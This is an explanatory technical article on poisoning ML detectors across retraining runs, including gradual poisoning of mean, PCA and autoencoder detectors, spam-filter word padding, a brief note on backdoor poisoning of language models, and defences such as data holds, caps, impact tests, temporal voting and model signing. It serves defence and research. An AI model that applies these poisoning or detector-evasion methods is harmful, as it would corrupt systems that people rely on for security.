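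Someone could alter a stored model file on any day, including between retraining runs. Frequent retraining can limit the damage if the payment company trains each model from scratch, because tomorrow's release will replace a model that was altered today. However, an intruder who still has access could alter the new one too. If the company instead starts each run from the current version, the alteration may carry over to later models. Older files also need protection, because a rollback could put an altered version into service.

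### What successive versions reveal

Releasing an updated model also gives away information about the data added since the last release, because that data changes the model's outputs. *Updates-Leak* (2019) studied what an attacker can learn by sending the same inputs to a model before and after an update. In its attacks, one neural network compresses the differences between the two sets of outputs, and another uses the result to infer information about the new data. When the update contained a single example, the researchers tried to infer its label and reconstruct it. For larger updates, they estimated the mix of labels and tried to reconstruct the individual examples. They reported promising results.

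Attackers can also learn about training data from a single version. Bursztein describes attacks that determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Comparing versions can show when the record was added, which may itself be sensitive. For example, if a hospital's model starts to reflect a patient's record after the March update, the patient probably received treatment shortly before then.

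A faster schedule gives an attacker more pairs of versions to compare, with fewer new records between them. The payment company adds about 30 million records between monthly releases and a million between daily ones. One record is hard to pick out even among a million, so the risk there is probably small. It would be larger for a hospital that retrains whenever it has a few dozen new patients, and larger still for a model that updates after each example, if an attacker can query it between examples. Training a neural network from scratch may obscure some of the changes caused by new records, because its outputs vary a little from run to run even on the same data.

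How much a retraining run exposes also depends on what outsiders can see. A card thief sees only whether a payment goes through, while a merchant who receives the exact fraud score learns much more from each query. Bursztein recommends giving users as little feedback as possible and delaying it, mainly to slow down attackers testing ways around a filter. The same precautions would make it harder for outsiders to compare model versions.

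### Which exposures grow with the number of releases

The table classifies each exposure by what increases it. "Neither" means the exposure depends mainly on something other than the number of releases or the passage of time, such as whether an engineer updates the packages. The table assumes every run leads to a release. If a company trains more often than it releases, the exposures from downloads, packages and credentials depend on the number of runs, while the exposure from comparing versions depends on the number of releases.

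| Exposure | Who can change it, or learn from it | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records created by customers | Anyone who can make a payment | Per-day | An attacker can make the same number of payments in a year under any schedule |
| Web data downloaded again for each run | Website owners, including buyers of expired domains | Per-release | Each download takes whatever the current owner provides |
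| Web data saved once and reused | Website owners, but only before the download | Neither | Later runs take in nothing new from the web |
| Public snapshots, such as Wikipedia's | Anyone who can edit the site | Per-release, up to the number of snapshots | Further runs reuse a snapshot the company already has |
| Labels and user feedback | Card issuers, merchants, cardholders and other users | Per-day | Attackers can send false reports at any time, and retraining affects only how soon they take effect |
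| Newest packages installed for each run | Package developers and anyone who steals their credentials | Per-release | Each installation could fall within an attack |
| Packages fixed by a lock file | The same people, but only when an engineer updates the list | Neither | Scheduled runs install no new code |
| Permanent automation credentials | Authorised staff and anyone who steals the credentials | Per-day | They work at any time |
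| Credentials issued for a single run | Anyone who controls the training machine during the run | Per-release | Each run creates another period when a valid credential exists |
| Stored model files | Staff, automation accounts and intruders with access to storage | Per-day | Someone can alter them between runs |
| Differences between versions | Anyone who can query both versions | Per-release | Each release provides another pair to compare |

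## How poisoning builds up over successive retraining runs

If the payment company uses its current model to screen new training data, the retraining schedule can change the effect of poisoned records, though it does not limit how many an attacker can send. The attacker starts with records that the current model only just accepts. After the company retrains on them, the new model accepts slightly more extreme records, and the attacker sends those next.

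*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how far an attacker can get this way against a very simple detector. The detector computes the mean of its training data and accepts any new record within a fixed radius r of that mean. It adds accepted records to its training data and discards the rest. It uses no labels, so whatever it accepts counts as normal. Several systems for spotting unusual network traffic have worked like this.

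Suppose a small shop runs such a detector on its payment amounts (the figures are invented). Genuine payments average $50 and the radius is $40, so the detector accepts anything from $10 to $90. A thief wants it to accept payments of $100. If the detector stores 1,000 payments, replacing an average one with a payment of $90 raises the mean by 4 cents. The detector now accepts payments up to $90.04, so the thief sends one of that amount. After 250 such steps, the mean has risen by $10 and the detector accepts $100.

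Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker gains most at each step by placing the new record on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The same arithmetic works for records with many characteristics. They assume that the attacker always knows the current model exactly, because someone who can watch the same traffic can build nearly the same model. The thief at the shop would have to find the limit by trial and error, which takes longer.

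### Keeping old data or forgetting it

The number of records the attacker needs depends on what the detector does with old data. Under Kloft and Laskov's average-out rule, the detector subtracts the current mean from its running total each time it adds a record, so the count stays at n. If the attacker supplies all the new data, moving the mean by D radii takes nD records. A detector that keeps all its data gives each new record slightly less weight than the last, so the same move takes at least n(e^D − 1) records. The table compares the two for n = 1,000.

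| Distance to move the mean | Records needed if the detector forgets old data | Records needed if it keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 radii | 250 | 284 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

Keeping all past data makes a distant target very hard for an attacker to reach, but it also makes the detector very slow to adapt to real changes in customers' habits, because after a million payments a new one has only a millionth of the weight. A company that retrains because of drift needs its model to forget old data, but forgetting also makes a distant target easy to reach.

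For nearby targets, it makes little difference whether the detector forgets old data or keeps everything. Kloft and Laskov tested their detector on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, using 20 kinds of real web server attack as targets. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At 0.18 radii, an attacker who supplied all the new data would need 180 records against a forgetful detector with n = 1,000 and 197 against one that kept everything.

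Changing which record is dropped doesn't help much either. Dropping a random record gives the attacker the same progress on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old record most similar to the new one, which might be expected to preserve variety. The attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of records sent, and in simulations with many characteristics it was faster than under average-out. In tests on real web requests, the attacker had to overwrite 2 to 35 percent of the 250 records in memory to succeed, or roughly 5 to 88.

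### Retraining more often with the same window

The calculations so far apply to a detector that updates after every record and an attacker who supplies all the new data. To isolate the effect of retraining frequency, suppose instead that the owner trains on a fixed-length window of the most recent records and retrains m times in the time it takes to replace the whole window. With a 90-day window, m is 1 if the owner retrains every 90 days, 3 if monthly and 90 if daily. The attacker supplies a share v of the new records, and honest customers supply the rest.

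Let c be the distance the mean has moved from its starting point. Each retraining replaces 1/m of the window. During the first turnover of the window, the records that drop out are all genuine, and so they average zero on this scale, as do the new genuine ones. The attacker's records sit on the edge of the accepted region, at c + r. The mean after the next retraining is therefore

c + (v/m)(c + r).

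Adding r to this shows that c + r grows by a factor of 1 + v/m at each retraining. Since c starts at zero, the mean has moved by

r((1 + v/m)^m − 1)

after the first full turnover. This is the formula for compound interest. Retraining more often is like paying the same annual interest in smaller and more frequent instalments.

| Retraining interval, 90-day window | m | Movement if v = 100% | If v = 50% | If v = 10% |
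|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 1.00r | 0.50r | 0.100r |
| 30 days | 3 | 1.37r | 0.59r | 0.103r |
| 1 day | 90 | 1.70r | 0.65r | 0.105r |

An attacker who supplies all the records gets 70 percent further if the owner retrains daily instead of every 90 days. An attacker who supplies a tenth of them gets only 5 percent further, because most of each new batch is genuine and there is little poison to compound. Retraining more than once a day would add almost nothing, since even continuous retraining would let the two attackers get only 1.72r and 0.105r, respectively.

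After the first turnover, poisoned records begin to drop out of the window too. The mean stops moving when the new records average exactly c, which happens when c = v(c + r), or

c = rv/(1 − v).

This limit does not depend on the number of retrainings. An attacker who supplies 10 percent of the data can never move the mean more than 0.111r, and one who supplies 50 percent can move it up to one full radius. Only an attacker who supplies all the data can move it without limit.

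Kloft and Laskov prove the same limit for the average-out rule. This rule removes part of the poisoned mean from the start, so with a 10 percent share, the mean has moved 0.066r after as many new records as the memory holds, compared with 0.105r when the oldest records drop out. A detector that keeps every record has the same limit but approaches it much more slowly. To get 95 percent of the way there, it must take in about 27 times the number of records it started with, compared with 3.3 times under average-out.

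The attacker reaches a given target sooner when the owner retrains more often. With a 10 percent share of the data and a target 0.05r away, the attacker succeeds after 44 days if the owner retrains daily, 60 days if monthly and 90 days if once per window. The length of the window matters more. If the owner retrains every 7 days on the last 7 days of data, the attacker can move the mean 0.100r in a week. If the owner retrains every 90 days on the last 90 days of data, the same shift takes three months. Engineers often shorten the window and the retraining interval together to follow drift more closely, and most of the attacker's extra speed then comes from the shorter window.

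The length of the window also determines how long poison lasts after an attack stops. The last poisoned record stays in a 90-day window for about 90 days, however often the owner retrains, unless somebody finds and removes it. Under average-out, the poison's effect fades but never disappears completely, and 37 percent of the shift it caused remains after one window's worth of honest records.

These results assume that the window starts clean, the radius never changes, the attacker's share stays constant and new records are ready for training at the next run, which may not hold in a real system. They also assume that genuine records keep the same average, so there is no genuine drift that could mask the attack. The attacker places every record perfectly, which exaggerates the threat. A fraud detector that learns from labels has a more complicated boundary than a circle around a mean, so the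 figures are not estimates for the payment company.

The risk of poisoning seems to depend partly on what share of the training data an outsider can supply. For a payment company that handles a million payments a day, 10 percent of the records would be 100,000 payments a day, but for a shop with 200 payments a day it would be 20. A company that trains a separate model for each shop may therefore make poisoning much easier. Kloft and Laskov likewise expect that poisoning would take a prohibitive amount of traffic on busy websites. For the web attacks they tested, their formula predicted that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of traffic. In simulations of two of these attacks, the one predicted to need 15.2 percent succeeded at 16 percent and failed at 14, and the one predicted to need 5.5 percent succeeded at 6 percent and failed at 4.5.

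With daily retraining and a 10 percent share, such an attack moves the mean by only about a thousandth of the radius per run. A test that compares each new model only with its predecessor would probably miss a shift this small, which is a reason to compare the new model with a fixed reference model as well.

### When the detector rejects genuine records

The limit v/(1 − v) assumes that the detector keeps accepting every genuine record. If the mean moves far enough, genuine records on the opposite side fall outside the radius, and the detector stops learning from them. Poison then makes up a larger share of the records it accepts, so the mean moves further and the detector rejects more genuine records.

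Suppose the shop's genuine payments are spread evenly between $15 and $85. The detector starts rejecting the smallest ones when the mean passes $55. The next table shows where the detector ends up for different attackers, first using the simple limit and then accounting for the rejected payments.

| Attacker's share of payments sent | Largest accepted payment, simple limit | Largest accepted payment, with rejections | Genuine payments rejected |
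|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $94.44 | $94.44 | none |
| 15% | $97.06 | $100.27 | 7.5% |
| 20% | $100.00 | $110.86 | 23% |
| 25% | $103.33 | no limit | eventually all |

At 15 percent, the simple formula predicts that the thief will fall short of $100, but the rejections shift the mean just far enough for the thief to reach it. Above about 22 percent, the mean no longer settles. This threshold depends on how closely the accepted region fits the genuine data. A tight radius blocks more attacks at first, but it also starts to exclude honest customers after a smaller shift in the mean.

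The rejections are also a warning. Kloft and Laskov propose setting a maximum rate α at which the detector may reject genuine records and restoring a safe earlier state if the rate exceeds it. Provided that genuine data are symmetrical about their mean, the average movement then stays below

r(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With v = 10 percent and α = 0.5 percent, the limit is 0.117r, slightly above the 0.111r from the simple formula. In tests on web traffic, a maximum of 0.5 percent was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. At the shop, that maximum would stop the attack when the largest accepted payment was about $95.35.

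To apply this rule, the owner needs a reliable way to measure the rate. Kloft and Laskov used a separate set of web requests known to be harmless. They also suggest collecting new data for, say, 24 hours before using it, to get enough records for a confident estimate. A system that updates after every record would have to act on much less evidence.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies poisoning of a more realistic detector, which looks for unusual traffic in a large computer network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It treats variation along those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when they leave too much of a measurement unexplained.

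An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along a particular network route first sends extra traffic along that route in uneven amounts. Because PCA captures variation, the detector learns that large swings on this route are normal and may later treat the flood as normal too.

Rubinstein and colleagues used traffic from Abilene, the Internet2 backbone, which had 144 routes between 12 sites. They retrained the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the old detector had flagged. In their first test, they let the attacker poison a single week of traffic, then simulated a flood on every route in every five-minute period of the following week.

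| Attacker's knowledge | Average extra traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | none | 3.67% |
| Current traffic on one link | 10% | 28% |
| All traffic on the network, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |

The attacker in the last row could not exist in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues included that case to find the limits of the method. The attacker in the middle row only needs to watch one link and add traffic when it is already busy. A 28 percent miss rate is more serious than it may look, because an attacker who fails can try again five minutes later.

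They then tested a slower attack, which they named Boiling Frog after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water warming. The attacker increases the traffic on the affected links by a fixed percentage each week. At 5 percent a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and at 15 percent a week it missed more than 70 percent. An attacker with only one week had to increase the average traffic by about 18 percent to make the detector miss half of the floods.

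Cleaning the training data each week did little to stop this. When traffic grew by 5 percent a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5 percent of the poison. When traffic grew by 15 percent a week, the detector rejected much more at first, but after about a month its rejection rate fell to the same level because it had learned from the poison it had missed. The same thing happens in the shop example, where each accepted payment makes a slightly larger one acceptable.

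Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on artificial traffic modelled on one real week, with no drift between weeks. They had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week even without an attacker. They argue that failure under easy, stable conditions is strong evidence against the detector. Still, the experiment does not show how quickly the attack would work amid real drift, which could hide the poison or undo some of its effect.

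In this experiment, the retraining interval and the training window were both one week, so every retraining replaced all the data. Rubinstein and colleagues note that their method does not depend on using a week. If the owner retrained daily on a single day's traffic, a three-step attack might take three days. But one day's traffic does not show how weekdays differ from weekends, so that detector would probably be worse in other ways. Daily retraining on the last seven days would keep the weekly pattern and replace only a seventh of the data at a time. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test that schedule, and the formula for the mean does not apply directly to PCA.

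Their defence, also called Antidote, keeps the same retraining schedule but reduces the influence of extreme values on the detector. Ordinary PCA measures spread by variance, which squares each distance from the mean, so a few extreme measurements can have a large effect. Antidote instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their median. For example, the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, the mean rises to about 209 but the median stays at 12. Antidote also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, and it assumes that large deviations are more common than in a normal distribution.

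In an illustration with 35 percent poisoning and an attacker who could see the whole network, the main pattern found by ordinary PCA shifted sharply towards the attacker's route, while the one found by Antidote moved much less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that Antidote limited the attacker's success across nearly all routes, rejected more of the poison and performed almost as well as ordinary PCA when nobody was attacking. However, an attacker who supplied more than half of the measurements could still move a median.

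### Two tests on a water plant

Neural networks may behave differently from either of these detectors. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder that monitored sensors in a small water-treatment plant built for research. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it should reconstruct normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The attacker controls a sensor and wants, for example, to report a low water level when the tank is full, so that the tank overflows.

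The owner retrains regularly on readings that have not raised an alarm, so the attacker has to shift the false readings a little at a time, without making the detector raise alarms about normal readings. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. They wrote two programs to plan the false readings. One moves in steps from normal readings towards the target, and the other works backwards through the training process to calculate which readings would help the attacker most.

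Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks from a public dataset recorded at the plant. They hid four, but only after making them smaller. For three of the four, adding two related sensors to the model prevented the poisoning. The detector had missed the smaller version of the fourth attack even without poisoning, and they could no longer hide that attack after halving the alarm threshold. They concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate, perhaps because the laws of physics tie the sensors' readings together, so false readings from one sensor soon conflict with those from another.

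They also found, using artificial signals, that the number of poison samples needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. The largest successful attack needed more poison samples than there were original training samples. The mean detector is similar, in that doubling n doubles the attacker's work. The language models were different, because about 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean text.

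A follow-up largely reversed the encouraging result. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, simulated seven attacks at the same plant and hid all of them when the detector examined two consecutive measurements at a time. The simpler program needed 1 to 11 poison samples per attack. These detectors already modelled three or four related sensors, so modelling related sensors together no longer gave the protection reported in 2020. The 2021 study built its attacks from normal data and changed the training procedure, and it is unclear which difference mattered most.

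Two changes to the detector made the attacks harder. When the detector examined 30 measurements at a time, the simpler program failed to hide one of the seven attacks and needed 5 to 39 samples to hide the others. Lowering the alarm threshold also increased the number of samples needed and blocked some attacks completely, but a threshold that is too low produces false alarms.

Retraining frequency probably matters more in this case than for an attacker who supplies a tenth of a shop's payments. Here, the attacker controls every reading from the affected sensor, which is closer to the case of v = 100 percent. Kravchik and colleagues also retrained the detector after each new poison sample, so the attacker has to wait for roughly one retraining per sample. An attack that needs 11 samples would then take 11 days with daily retraining, 11 weeks with weekly and 11 months with monthly.

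A longer attack is also more likely to fail. With unlimited time, Kravchik and colleagues could make the detector accept almost any target in their artificial signals. They consider attacks that long impractical in a real plant, because normal drift would make the earlier poison useless and an operator would have more time to notice. Their simulations included neither effect, so they do not show how slow a retraining schedule would have to be for these effects to stop an attack.

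Keeping the retraining schedule secret would delay an attack but not prevent it. According to Kravchik and colleagues, an attacker who does not know when the owner retrains can estimate the longest likely interval between retraining runs and space the poison samples further apart than that. If the plant retrained every week but the attacker allowed for a month, an attack with 11 samples would take about 11 months instead of 11 weeks.

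## Checking and holding new data before training

In the water-plant simulations, the owner trained on every reading that had not raised an alarm. A company can be much more selective. Before training on a record, it can note where the record came from, limit how much one source contributes, wait for complaints, and test the record's effect on the model. It can also limit how far recent data alone can change a decision. Some of these controls have almost no downside, but others delay honest data along with poisoned data, which loses part of the accuracy gained by retraining often.

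### Recording origin and arrival time

The payment company can store the merchant, card, account and device behind each payment, the source of the label, and the times when the payment and the label arrived. It can also list the records used in each training run. Keeping this information doesn't delay training. It stops few attacks by itself, but it lets the company repair affected models later. When investigators expose a fraud ring, the company can find all the ring's payments, identify the models trained on them, and leave those payments out of the next run.

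Arrival times are useful because an attacker can't easily fake them. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that an attacker may create any number of records and choose when to submit them, but can't date them before the attack began. This is only true if the company sets the date itself. The company should also date each record by its latest change, including any change to its label. If a dishonest merchant reports in March that a legitimate payment from January was fraudulent, the record should be dated March, because that is when the false information arrived.

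A company that downloads web data can also check that the data has not changed. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a checksum for every picture in a dataset, and the maintainers of six large datasets have since done so. A downloader who compares checksums will reject any picture substituted by the new owner of an expired domain, but will also reject pictures that a website has merely resized. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. A checksum that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a false picture to match it. Checksums also cannot verify new records, which have no earlier version to compare against.

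### Limiting each contributor

A cap on each contributor's share of the data limits how far one attacker can move a model. For the simple mean detector, an attacker with 10 percent of the data could move the mean by at most 0.111 radii. A cap of 1 percent would reduce this limit to about 0.010 radii.

The cap fails if the attacker can pretend to be many people. If 250 payments were enough to poison the detector and the company admitted at most 10 per card, the attacker would need 25 cards, which is not many for a fraud ring. Wang and Feizi make the same objection to defences that assume a limited number of poisoned records. A cap probably works better on something hard to get, such as a merchant account that requires identity checks. For web data, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker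 to control many sites.

Counting records can also understate a contributor's influence. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The user correctly labels it as spam, and the filter starts to treat those words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail.

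The attack messages made up 1 percent of the mail but far more of the text. At 2 percent of the mail, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original dataset. A cap on words would remove most of that text, while a cap on messages would have to be very tight to stop the attack. A payment record has a fixed number of fields, so an attacker can't pad it in the same way. But a few payments can still strongly influence the model if they are the only examples of a rare pattern.

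A cap on how many payments from one source enter the training data adds no delay, but it can slow learning about a new fraud method that appears in one place. If thieves test stolen cards with 500 payments to one charity and the company admits only 50 payments from that charity, the next model trains on at most a tenth of the fraudulent payments. Investigators could exempt payments they have checked themselves from the cap.

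### Holding data

A hold period helps only if someone is likely to find the bad data during the hold. On Wikipedia, volunteers often do. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits reversed from 50 to 90 percent, cutting vandalism in the snapshot to a fifth. They measured only edits that someone eventually reversed, so the share of all bad edits caught would be lower. They also warn that an attacker could choose articles with few readers or make changes that look correct to a human reviewer. The site would have to accept changes only from trusted editors during the hold, since an attacker could otherwise delete good text in that time.

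A three-week hold would let the payment company correct most of the frauds first recorded as genuine, since nearly all reports arrive by then. It would not help with the fraud ring that buys gift cards with its own cards, because nobody will report those payments.

Each day of holding makes the newest training data one day older. In the back-test, each extra day of age cost the company $200 a day, so a one-day hold would cost $73,000 a year, whatever the retraining interval. Suppose the company expects two poisoning attempts a year and the hold raises the chance of catching each by 10 percentage points. The hold then saves money only if a successful attack would cost more than $365,000. If the company already waits 21 days for labels, the hold can run during that wait and adds no cost.

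Holding new data also slows an attacker who must see each step take effect before trying the next, but so does retraining less often. The table compares three schedules against the largest attack on the water plant's two-measurement detectors, which needed 11 steps. It uses the payment company's invented costs and assumes labels arrive immediately.

| Schedule | Time for 11 steps | Average age of newest training data | Extra loss per day |
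|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, no hold | 11 days | 1.5 days | $300 |
| Weekly, no hold | 77 days | 4.5 days | $900 |
| Daily, 7-day hold | about 88 days | 8.5 days | $1,700 |

Weekly retraining slows the attacker nearly as much as holding the data does, at about half the cost. A hold is therefore an expensive way to delay the attacker unless someone examines the data or new information arrives during it.

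The company could vary how long it holds data, adding frauds confirmed by its own investigators to the training set at once and holding payments from new merchants for several weeks. Some evidence of new fraud would then reach the model quickly, though an attacker could avoid the longer hold by opening merchant accounts well in advance.

### Testing the effect of new data

A company can also test how a new record affects the model. Nelson and colleagues tried this against their own attack with a method called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, they drew 20 old messages for training and 50 for testing, then trained the filter with and without the new message and compared the errors. They did this for five random draws and rejected the message if it increased errors too much on average.

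Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, whereas none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary ones. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. Each new message was one of only 21 in its training set, which made single messages unusually influential.

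Adding one payment to 90 million would have no detectable effect. The payment company could use small training sets too, but testing a million payments a day with five draws each would mean training at least five million small models. Testing a batch at a time, such as all of one merchant's payments from the past day, would be more practical and might take hours rather than days.

The method failed against a more selective attack, in which a contractor who wants to win a bid sends the victim spam containing the names of competing companies and their products. The filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam and may later hide a competitor's offer. The attack affects a future message, so a test on old messages may not show the damage. The test would also miss a backdoor, because the test data is unlikely to contain the attacker's pattern.

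Data that does only a little harm can also pass, because the cut-off has to allow for ordinary variation. In the spam experiment, an attack message that did no more harm than the worst ordinary spam would have got through. Suppose the payment company rejects any daily batch that lowers the share of known frauds caught by more than 0.2 percentage points. An attacker who lowers it by 0.1 points a day passes every time, and after 30 days the share has fallen by 3 points. The company could find the accumulated damage by also comparing a model trained with the last 30 days of data to one trained without it.

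When fraud really does change, the company may reject the data it needs if it tests new data only on old payments. For example, once thieves start using one-dollar donations to check whether stolen cards work, correct new labels contradict the old ones and so appear harmful. Testing on recent payments would avoid this, but those payments might include the attacker's. A few hundred recent payments checked by investigators would make a safer test set.

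Batch tests matter more when each new model starts from the previous one, since the effects of one bad batch may persist. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can alter only the current batch and knows nothing about the model or the other batches. Ordinary image corruptions were enough to damage both what the model had already learned and its ability to learn from later batches. Pawlak and colleagues propose identifying such a batch by how it changes the model's weights.

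### Telling poison from drift

Poisoned records and records of genuine drift can both look unusual compared with older data. If the company rejects all unusual records, it loses the first evidence of new fraud, but training on all of them may let in poison. A drift alarm isn't enough to distinguish the two. In the tests reported in *Online AutoML*, a few alarms coincided with poisoning, but most did not.

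Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to distinguish backdoored files from merely new ones by adding noise. They overwrote more and more of a file's features with values from other files and measured the percentage change in the model's raw score for the malicious class. If a malicious file contains the pattern for a backdoor that the model has already learned, overwriting enough features breaks the pattern, and the score changes sharply. A file that is merely new has no such pattern, so its score should change less.

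They first tested this on network traffic, using models trained on data in which 5 percent of the harmless samples were poisoned. To imitate drift, they left one application out of training. When that application was Gmail and they overwrote 100 features, the average score changed by about 225 percent for poisoned samples, 150 percent for Gmail and 25 to 75 percent for familiar traffic. When they left out Tinba, a malicious botnet, the poisoned samples still stood out, but Tinba's traffic looked much like the familiar traffic. On Android apps, the scores of poisoned samples again changed most, followed by those of unfamiliar malware.

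Tools built to detect only poisoning or only drift did worse. DUBIOUS, an earlier poison detector, caught 96 percent of poisoned network samples but had an error rate of 32 percent, mostly because it flagged harmless traffic. Its error rate rose to 72 percent on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. The drift detector CADE could not reliably separate poisoned Android apps from drifting ones.

The models in the noise test already contained the backdoor, which is an important limitation for retraining. A pattern a model has never learned should have no special effect on its score, so the test would probably miss the first poisoned records. The company could train a trial model on the new batch and run the test on that model. But Yudin and colleagues designed the method to recognise malicious inputs that use a backdoor, and it may work less well on the harmless records that plant one. They also kept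 only the network models on which the attack worked more than 75 percent of the time, and a weaker backdoor might be harder to detect.

The test adds computing time but not days of delay. The network experiment used 100 altered copies of each sample at every noise level, and the Android experiment used 10,000, so the payment company would probably test only its most unusual records. Such filters still offer incomplete protection, and *ADAPT* (2025), which describes a method for updating malware detectors as malware changes, calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge.

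### Voting among models from different periods

Some poison may pass every check. Wang and Feizi therefore propose a way to admit new data without letting the newest data decide an answer alone. They measure an attack by its timing and place no limit on the number of records the attacker adds or removes. If the periods are numbered in order, then

earliness = last period of data collection − first poisoned period + 1

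duration = last poisoned period − first poisoned period + 1.

For example, if an attacker poisons data in March and April and the company collects data until the end of June, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two. By contrast, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) measures an attacker by the number of batches poisoned and the amount of poison allowed in each.

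Wang and Feizi call their defence temporal aggregation. In each period, the owner trains a new model on the last n periods of data. For each input, the owner uses the most common answer from the latest k models. This vote limits the influence of a few bad models, much as Antidote's medians limit the influence of a few extreme measurements.

An attack that began within the last τ periods can have affected only the latest τ models. Let A be the number of older models that vote for the winning answer and B the number that vote for a rival. In the worst case, all τ newer models vote for the rival because of the attack. The answer still stands if

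A > B + τ.

The owner can check this for each decision by counting votes, without knowing whether an attack took place.

Suppose the payment company has nine models, and they vote 8 to 1 that a payment is fraudulent, with the oldest dissenting. If an attack began within the last three periods, the six older models are unaffected and vote 5 to 1. Even if all three newer models switched, the vote would be 5 to 4 and the company would still block the payment. If the attack began four periods ago, only five models are certain to be unaffected. They vote 4 to 1, and the other four could make the result 4 to 5, which would let the payment through. The guarantee therefore covers three periods. If the newest model had dissented instead of the oldest, it would cover four.

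Three periods are three months if the company trains monthly, but only three days if it trains daily. The next table assumes that each model learns from one period of data.

| Retraining interval | Protection for the 8-to-1 vote | Time until five of nine models have learned a new fraud method | Average extra age of the voting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 90 days | about 150 days | 120 days |
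| 7 days | 21 days | about 35 days | 28 days |
| 1 day | 3 days | about 5 days | 4 days |

The drawback is that when a new fraud method appears, the eight older models can outvote the newest one, even if it recognises the method. The vote treats a genuine change the same way as a poisoned one, so the company has to wait until five models have learned the method. If the vote performs about as well as a single model of average age, which is only a rough guess, nine daily models would cost about $800 a day in extra losses. The payment company's straight line can't be used to estimate the losses from nine monthly models, because the company measured decay only up to 30 days.

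Training more often does not remove this trade-off, because most of the votes would still have to come from models trained before the attack. To protect a unanimous answer from an attack begun within the last 90 days, the company would need at least 7 monthly models or 181 daily ones.

Wang and Feizi give a second guarantee for short attacks, even ones that happened long ago. An attack lasting τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 models, because each model trains on n periods. The 8-to-1 vote therefore survives any attack lasting three periods if each model trains on one period of data, but only a one-period attack if each trains on three. The payment company's 90-day window would make this guarantee useless for nine daily models, since a single day of poison from 40 days ago would be in the training data of all nine.

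Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 news categories. They simulated monthly retraining and tested on the last 35 months, training each model only on earlier headlines. With 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, a sizeable share of correct answers was provably safe from attacks begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and a sizeable share was safe from attacks lasting up to 6 to 9 months. Using more models reduced accuracy only slightly.

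The effect of adding older data varied widely by category. Overall, a model trained on the latest month classified 54.1 percent of headlines correctly, compared with 53.2 percent for one trained on the latest 12 months. With the longer period, accuracy fell from 59.0 to 25.6 percent for world news but rose from 52.3 to 62.3 percent for travel. These figures come from single models rather than votes, but they show that older data can greatly reduce accuracy in a fast-changing category. A fraud team should therefore back-test the vote on new fraud methods separately from the rest.

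Temporal aggregation needs little extra computation for training, because the company trains one new model per period and reuses the others, but each payment needs nine scores instead of one. Wang and Feizi suggest letting the models share most of their computation and differ only in their final layers, which would help a detector that has to decide in under 100 milliseconds. Anyone who poisons the shared part could affect every vote, so the company would have to keep that part fixed or protect it separately.

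## Testing, releasing and reversing a retrained model

Some poisoned or faulty records will get past every check on the data, so the payment company also has to check the model it trains on them. It first confirms that its training job produced the model file. The model then has to pass the release gate, a set of tests on data kept out of training. Next, the new model scores live payments alongside the old one, but only the old model's scores are used to decide payments. If the results are good, the company uses the new model for a small share of payments, then a larger share, and finally all of them. It keeps the old model ready in case it has to switch back.

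These steps take time, and a team that releases every day has to shorten some of them.

### Verifying the model file

An intruder with access to storage could replace the model after it has passed its tests. A digital signature lets the company detect this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. A program computes a checksum for each file in the model, lists the checksums and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its catalogue.

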